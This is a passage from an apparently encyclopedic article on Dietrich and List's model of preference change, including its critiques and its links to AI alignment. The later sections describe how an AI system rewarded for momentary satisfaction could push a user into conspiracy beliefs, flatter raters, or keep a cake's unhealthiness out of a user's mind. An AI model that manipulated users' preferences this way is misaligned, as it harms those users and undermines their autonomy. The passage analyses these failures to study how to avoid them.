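If both properties are salient, Paris prefers medicine to biology and biology to physics. If only G is salient, she prefers medicine to the other two. If only L is salient, she is indifferent between medicine and biology and prefers both to physics. If neither is salient, she doesn't care which she studies. None of these states makes her prefer physics to medicine. Paris could become an enthusiastic mathematician only if her weighing relation changed, and the model doesn't explain how that could happen.

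One could insist that a person with this weighing relation will never prefer physics. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that no principle of rationality seems to require people to always weigh the same reasons in the same way. Postulating this constraint as a law of psychology would be bold, since psychologists rarely find laws that strict. They conclude that changes of salience are one type of preference change among others.

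A defender of the model can question the example's assumption that only two properties can ever motivate Paris. Perhaps she discovers the elegance of mathematical proofs. If G has a weight of 1, L a weight of −2 and elegance a weight of 4, the model still reproduces her original ranking, but physics beats medicine by 2 to 1 once all three properties are salient. As with the vegan restaurant, there must be evidence of the new motive besides the new preference. The reply also does not cover the case where Paris comes to enjoy even dull calculations that have no elegance, because then the way she weighs mathematics has changed.

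The objection also applies to the businessman. Suppose his old life had the property of making him rich, a life of charity has the property of helping others, and he had always ranked {rich} above {helps others}. If the crash only makes the good of others salient, he will go on making money. He can come to prefer charity only if wealth also stops motivating him. The model can't represent a change in which money still motivates him but he stops giving it more weight than other people's welfare, and such a change doesn't seem far-fetched.

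In the *Noûs* paper, Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can affect the weighing relation as well as the motivating reasons, and they observe that moral philosophers often argue about how much weight various reasons deserve. But a change in the weighing relation lies outside the model, which assigns exactly one preference order to each motivational state. Someone whose weighing relation had changed could be in the same state twice and have different preferences each time. The model could describe her preferences before and after the change, but not explain the change itself. The open question also limits what the model implies about disagreement. Two citizens who disagree about a policy because different properties motivate them can discuss which properties ought to, but Dietrich and List call the situation "more complicated" when the citizens weigh the same properties differently.

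In Strohmaier and Messerli's own theory, preferences differ in how strongly a person is committed to them. Paris and a fellow student, Doyle, both prefer medicine to physics, and both see a patient die. Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays in medicine, although neither has learned anything relevant and they had wanted to study medicine equally strongly. Strohmaier and Messerli propose that Paris's preference is more robust, meaning that only a more intense experience would overturn it.

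Dietrich and List's model can capture something similar. Strohmaier and Messerli credit List with suggesting that a preference is robust if it persists when the person's motivating reasons change. Suppose Paris has the weighing relation above, while Doyle's is {L, G} > {G} > {L} > ∅. When both properties are salient, both students prefer medicine to physics. If the death leaves only mathematics salient to them, Doyle switches to preferring physics, while Paris still prefers medicine. So two people can differ in how easily they change their minds without any change in their weighing relations.

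### Whether the change is fundamental

Strohmaier and Messerli also doubt that the model shows fundamental preferences changing. They call a preference fundamental only if no other preferences and beliefs ground or justify it. A commuter's preference for the train is not fundamental if it rests on her preference for arriving on time and her beliefs about trains. In Dietrich and List's model, a preference between two cakes rests on the weighing relation and the motivational state. If the weighing relation is a preference, the preference between cakes is also derived, and no fundamental preference has changed.

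Dietrich and List have more or less granted the premise, since they call the weighing relation a fundamental preference relation in their follow-up work. Strohmaier and Messerli consider whether the two relations could still be separated by different requirements, such as allowing ties in only one of them, and dismiss this as a technicality. A less trivial difference is that the car buyer's weighing relation was cyclic although her preferences in each state were transitive, and it is odd to call a cyclic relation someone's fundamental preferences. But this distinguishes the two relations only when the weighing relation is cyclic.

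Much of this dispute is about what "fundamental" means. Dietrich and List apply the word to preferences over fully described outcomes, and the businessman's preferences of that kind change without any new belief, although his fundamental preferences in Strohmaier and Messerli's sense stay the same. Neither side thinks he must have learned something. The objection does count against a stronger reading of the model, on which the crash gave him new basic values. According to the model, he was already disposed before the crash to choose charity if he came to be in his present state.

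Later work in economics treats more of the person as fixed. Boissonnet and colleagues assume a stable ranking of combinations of attributes, which they call a fundamental preference, and add a "meta-preference" by which the person decides which attributes should count. An employer who realises that gender has influenced her hiring can make it irrelevant. She can make it relevant again only if her attitude to some other attribute has changed in the meantime, because otherwise the reversal would show that she had failed to think the matter through. She also can't reconsider an attribute until she becomes aware of it, which is why she doesn't settle on her favourite set of attributes at once. Two voters who start with identical preferences can therefore end up opposed if one hears of a politician's corruption before learning the politician's party and the other hears of it afterwards. Boissonnet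 and colleagues thus offer a reason why the motivational state changes, which Dietrich and List do not, but it applies only to changes that a person makes deliberately and so doesn't cover those caused by an event such as a plane crash.

### Salient properties and reasons

Schwarz argues that many ordinary reasons could not be motivating reasons in Dietrich and List's sense. Someone is walking in the rain with an umbrella, and the rain is a good reason to carry it. But an alternative in the model must include everything she cares about. In one alternative, it rains, she carries an umbrella, her arm is in a slightly awkward position and she stays warm and dry. In the other, it rains, she has no umbrella, her hands are free and she gets cold and wet. She prefers the first because she stays warm and dry. It rains in both alternatives, and she doesn't value the rain unless she likes it for its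 own sake.

Schwarz concludes that reasons have two roles. Some concern what ultimately matters to a person, such as being warm. Others are facts that bear on whether an option will achieve what matters to her, such as that it is raining or that coffee will keep her awake in a meeting. On this view, the model covers only reasons of the first sort.

Once the model includes uncertain prospects, facts that bear on achieving what she values can enter it through her probabilities. Suppose being dry has a weight of 10 and having both hands free a weight of 1, and let r be the probability of rain. Carrying the umbrella is worth 10. Leaving it at home is worth 1 + 10(1 − r), so she should carry it if r is above 0.1. A dark cloud that raises r gives her a reason to take the umbrella without changing her motivational state. Dietrich and List say they are concerned with reasons for preferences, and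 they admit that a formal theory may not capture every established use of the word "reason". The umbrella example therefore shows that their sense of the word is much narrower than the everyday one, but it is not a counterexample to their theorems.

Schwarz's argument also bears on Dietrich and List's case for allowing properties to interact. It suggests a simpler description of the guest at the January party, in which she switches from salad to stew because the stew will keep her warm and the salad won't. On that description, the new property distinguishes the dishes, and the case no longer conflicts with Axiom 3.

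Schwarz also complains that Dietrich and List never give an informative account of what it is for a property to be "selected", which is Schwarz's word for motivationally salient. Schwarz uses an example about the colour of coffee cups to show that correct predictions are not enough to identify the selected properties. Schwarz suggests a definition on their behalf: a property is selected if and only if it is a reason for the person's preferences over the alternatives. This gives the right result for the cups, but then the model can't also explain what reasons are, and it is unclear how attention relates to selection.

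This charge is fair to the formal theory, but Dietrich and List's three sketches of what makes a property motivating would each answer it, because one could try to detect whether a person conceptualises, vividly understands or attends to something without relying on her preferences. The sketches also suggest different causes of change. Dietrich and List mention that a survivor's account of a war can give listeners a sense of what it was like, and this might move a policy-maker who already knew the facts. They add that neither conceptualising a property nor understanding it vividly amounts to judging that it ought to count. They think attention fits such judgments best, since people have some control over the criteria they use. If the businessman began to dwell on other people's needs after the crash, or grasped for the first time what it is to be helpless, a change in his motivational state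 explains his new life. But if we know only that he now prefers charity, saying that other people's welfare has come to motivate him just redescribes the preference.

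## Learning and respecting preferences that change

To explain a changed preference instead of just redescribing it, an observer has to say in advance what will motivate the person and when. In the game theory paper, Dietrich and List do this by linking motivational states to contexts. A context is any situation that an observer can identify, such as the set of options on offer, the wording of a question, a social role or an event in the person's life. The model becomes testable once a researcher adds three hypotheses:

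- which motivational states are possible for the person;
- which state each context brings about, given by a function f from contexts to states;
- what the person's weighing relation is.

Together these imply a preference order for every context, and therefore a choice, if people choose what they prefer. Suppose a researcher hypothesises that the cake customer attends only to health after the gym and only to sweetness after the cinema, and that she likes both properties. Offered a plain healthy cake and a sweet unhealthy one, she should take the healthy one after the gym and the sweet one after the cinema. If she does the opposite, either the model or one of the hypotheses is false.

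A stubborn theorist can always keep the model and blame a failed prediction on some other hypothesis. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, the published version of *Reason-Based Rationalization*, reply that this is true of any scientific theory. When Mercury strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier postulated an extra planet, Vulcan, rather than give up the theory.

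Even a single hypothesis can have testable consequences. If at most three properties can be salient at once, alternatives can present at most 2³ = 8 combinations of salient properties. By Axiom 1, the person is indifferent between alternatives that present the same combination, so her preference order has at most eight indifference classes (groups of alternatives that she likes equally). Someone who strictly ranks nine cakes on one occasion refutes the hypothesis. If the weighing relation is separable, adding the same properties to two cakes should not reverse her preference between them, as long as her motivational state stays the same. Dietrich and List offer these as toy examples, which show that evidence could count against the model but do not test it against rival theories.

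The tests also depend on which properties the theorist may use. If "being this cake in this context" counts as a property, the model can fit any choices. In their 2016 paper, Dietrich and List therefore ask theorists to admit only properties that could plausibly matter to the person. The standard theory needs a similar restriction, because it can also fit any choices if the theorist describes options so finely that each occurs in only one context.

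### Inferring what motivates someone

One choice reveals little about a customer. For example, a customer might choose cake b, which is healthy but not sweet, over cake c, which is sweet but unhealthy. At least three kinds of customer would do this, and they differ in what they would do if offered b and cake a, which is both sweet and healthy.

| Salient properties | Weighing relation | Why she takes b over c | Choice between a and b |
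|---|---|---|---|
| Health only | {H} > ∅ | b is healthy | Either |
| Both | {S, H} > {H} > {S} | Health outweighs sweetness | a |
| Sweetness only | ∅ > {S} | She dislikes sweetness | b |

The second choice helps to tell these customers apart, although someone who attends only to health may pick either cake and so could match either of the other customers by chance. It helps only if the customer's motivational state hasn't shifted between choices. Suppose she takes b over c at noon and a over b in the evening. She may have both health and sweetness in mind all day and give health more weight. Or she may think only of health at noon and only of sweetness, which she likes, in the evening. Offering b and c again in the evening would show which is true, because she would still take b in the first case but would take c in the second. Someone who suspects a shift should therefore repeat an old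 comparison before drawing conclusions from a new one.

Schwarz raises a similar difficulty about a single choice. Someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee is served in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A theorist who takes the cup's colour to be the only salient property will predict the choice correctly, even though the colour is not a reason for it.

The obvious test is to swap the cups. If the colour explanation is right, the person will now take the tea. An appendix to the 2016 paper generalises this test by defining a property as "revealed motivationally salient" in a context if adding it to one of two options, or removing it, can change what the person chooses while the features of the context stay the same. The context must stay fixed because someone who ignores sun protection on a cloudy day may care about it on a sunny one.

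The test requires suitable pairs of options, which may not exist. In the election where the older candidates are exactly the experienced ones, no choice can show which property moves the voter. The test also addresses only part of Schwarz's complaint, since it provides evidence that a property is salient but doesn't explain what salience is.

Changes of context make inference harder still. Dietrich and List distinguish two ways a context can affect choices. It can change which properties are salient, or the salient properties can themselves concern the context, as when a polite guest avoids taking the last apple. They describe Coco, who picks any fruit from a basket unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, in which case he picks one of the largest. Two explanations fit his choices equally well. The natural one is that the smell of chocolate makes him hungry, so size becomes salient.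 The other is that size and the presence of chocolate are always salient to him, and his weighing relation ranks combinations of properties by size only when they include the presence of chocolate.

Dietrich and List prove that for any explanation on which the motivational state varies with the context, there is another on which it stays constant and the choices are the same. So unless the properties a theorist may use are restricted, choices alone cannot show that anyone's motivational state has changed. That is a serious limitation for a model whose main purpose is to explain changes of preference by changes of state. The limitation also matters to someone deciding how to treat Coco. On the first explanation, chocolate changes what he cares about, and a host who wants him to take a large fruit could exploit this. On the second, he has a stable taste for large fruit when chocolate is around.

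Dietrich and List suggest using evidence besides choices to decide between such explanations, such as what people say or how their brains respond to particular properties. They suspect that people know what they are attending to better than they know what drew their attention to it. If so, Coco's report that he was thinking about size deserves more trust than his view on whether the chocolate made him do so. They also recommend parsimony, but it can favor either explanation, because a motivational state that never changes may have to contain many properties.

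The choice of explanation also affects predictions. A preference order over familiar options doesn't show how a person would rank an unfamiliar one, but someone who knows that she always picks the largest fruit can predict her choice among fruits she has never seen. Such predictions are reliable only if the contexts observed so far have revealed every feature that can change her motivational state. An observer who has never seen a shopper near luxury goods can't tell whether their presence would change what she cares about.

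### Explained, justified and justifiable preferences

Knowing everything that motivates someone doesn't settle whether others should go along with their preferences. In the *Noûs* paper, Dietrich and List distinguish between explaining a preference and justifying it.

- To explain a preference is to show that it follows from the person's motivating reasons and weighing relation.
- A preference is justified if, in addition, her motivating reasons are a permissible set of normative reasons and she weighs them in an acceptable way.
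- A preference is justifiable if some permissible set of reasons and some acceptable weighing relation would lead to it, even if she reached it by another route.

Dietrich and List give the example of a policy-maker who supports invading an oil-producing country because it would make oil cheap. The prospect of cheap oil explains his preference, but hardly any mainstream theory of just war would accept it as a justification. A preference can also be justifiable without being justified. Suppose a councillor wants a new hospital instead of a stadium because her brother's firm would build it. The needs of patients would support the same preference, but they don't motivate her. If she cites those needs when a journalist questions her, she offers what Dietrich and List call an ex post rationalisation.

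Justification depends on both the reasons and the weighing relation, so a preference can be unjustified because the person has the wrong reasons, as the councillor does, or because he weighs the right ones badly. A reckless driver, for example, may consider both the danger to pedestrians and the inconvenience of arriving late, but give a few minutes more weight than a life.

In the game theory paper, Dietrich and List represent a normative theory by an ideal function, which assigns to each context the properties that ought to count in that context, and by constraints on the weighing relation. A utilitarian theory counts properties that describe anyone's welfare and ranks combinations by total welfare. A self-interest theory counts only properties that affect the person herself. A Rawlsian theory counts the resources of the worst-off members of society. The model can express all three and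 is neutral between them.

A helper who satisfies only justified preferences has to judge other people's reasons and may become paternalistic. The alternative is to satisfy any preference he can explain, but then he serves whatever motivational state the person happens to be in, including one the helper caused.

### AI systems that influence preferences

Some research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, addresses the second danger. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe that alignment techniques usually represent a person's preferences by one fixed reward function, which scores the system's actions. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, in which a system repeatedly chooses an action that earns a reward and affects the situation it will face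 next. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward. Their extension adds the person's cognitive state θ at each step. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

A cognitive state is broader than a motivational state because it includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues cite Dietrich and List when they ask whether changes in derived preferences should be treated differently from changes in fundamental ones, but leave the question open.

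In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores these actions differently as a conspiracy theorist than he does in his natural state.

| | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

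Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, and Bob scores each action by the preferences he has at the time. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns 100, and leaving him alone earns 30. Over any period longer than two steps, the system does best by influencing Bob from the start, even though natural Bob wants it never to influence him.

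Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in a second example, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge, while energised Diana is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with natural Bob over influenced Bob, but with energised Diana over tired Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only the reward functions and the ways they change can give both answers.

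Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find flaws in all of them.

| Objective | How it evaluates the system's actions | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's reward function at each step | Can reward making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the reward function the person ends up with | Ignores what earlier selves wanted |
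| Initial reward | By the reward function the person starts with | Can lock in preferences the person would outgrow |
| Natural shifts | By the reward functions the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how the person's reward function evolves | Often permits only inaction |
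| Myopic reward | By the current reward function, one step ahead | Can favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | By one reward function that the designer regards as correct | Someone has to decide which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Accepts only policies that every reward function rates at least as highly as inaction, and picks an efficient one | Often permits only inaction |

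The initial-reward objective has a less obvious flaw, which is that ignoring later preferences doesn't stop a system from changing them. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even after he has come to hate it.

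Carroll and colleagues match these objectives, with some simplification, to techniques in use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the real-time objective, because users click on what they prefer at the time. Training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers resembles the final-reward objective, and may encourage flattery, since a chatbot can earn a high rating by winning over the rater. The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows every reward function. Having to learn these functions from data would add difficulties without removing the problem that preferences change. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it fails with real users.

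### Which motivational state deserves respect

Dietrich and List's model suggests how an assistant could exploit its user without giving her false information. Suppose a customer gives sweetness a weight of +1 and unhealthiness a weight of −2, and a café sells a plain, healthy cake and a sweet, unhealthy one. If both properties are salient, the sweet cake is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and the plain one 0, so she takes the plain cake. If only sweetness is salient, the sweet cake is worth +1, so she takes that. An assistant rewarded for her current satisfaction gets +1 if it keeps unhealthiness out of her mind and 0 if both properties are salient. It can keep unhealthiness out of her mind by showing her pictures of icing, even though she knows throughout that the cake is unhealthy.

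The illustration assumes that her ratings track a single weighing function in both states. The function W in Dietrich and List's Theorem 2* is essentially unique up to the choice of zero and unit. But her preferences compare options only within a state, so adding 5 to the value of every option in one state would not change them. It is therefore a further psychological assumption that the sweet cake satisfies her more in one state than the plain cake does in the other. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute both such comparisons between a person's selves at different times and the practice of adding up satisfaction over time.

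Even if the assumption holds, W doesn't settle what the assistant should do, although it is one stable function that covers every state. Carroll and colleagues' argument against a single context-dependent reward function applies here. A designer can always include the person's state in the description of the situation and use one function for all of it. If the assistant then maximises the total value as the customer sees it at each moment, the designer has chosen the real-time objective, and the assistant will hide the unhealthiness. If the designer means a different objective, the single function doesn't specify it. Similarly, the weighing relation ranks combinations of properties but doesn't determine which properties should count.

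The state in which more properties are salient takes more into account, but it doesn't always deserve more respect. It does in the case of the cakes, but not in the case of the man who fights his addiction, who has more salient properties inside the bar than outside it and wants to avoid that state. Nor does an employer judge applicants better by attending to their gender as well as their skills. To say which state deserves respect, one needs something like Dietrich and List's ideal function, or the person's own view of what should motivate her. Carroll and colleagues' framework doesn't explicitly include such a view, but they suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one cognitive state to another. One source of such evaluations would be the meta-preferences that Boissonnet and colleagues describe, by which people decide which attributes should count.

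A more radical response is to stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. Dietrich and List also hold that preferences are not basic, and their model makes this idea precise. A norm such as politeness can enter the model as a property of choosing an option in a context. But as a motivating reason, it affects a person's preferences only as much as her weighing relation allows, and not at all when it isn't salient to her. A norm that binds her whether or not she cares about it is a normative reason, which has to come from outside the model.

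An assistant that has learned a person's weights can still use the model to predict how she would evaluate an option in each of her states, including states she is not in now. Suppose the café also sells a cake that is both sweet and healthy. With the weights above, this cake is worth +1 when only sweetness is salient and +1 when both properties are, and no other cake is worth more in any state. The assistant can recommend it without deciding which state's preferences to respect, and even the cautious ParetoUD objective would allow this. If the café has only the original two cakes, recommending the sweet one instead of the plain one is a gain of 1 by the first state's standards and a loss of 1 by the second's.
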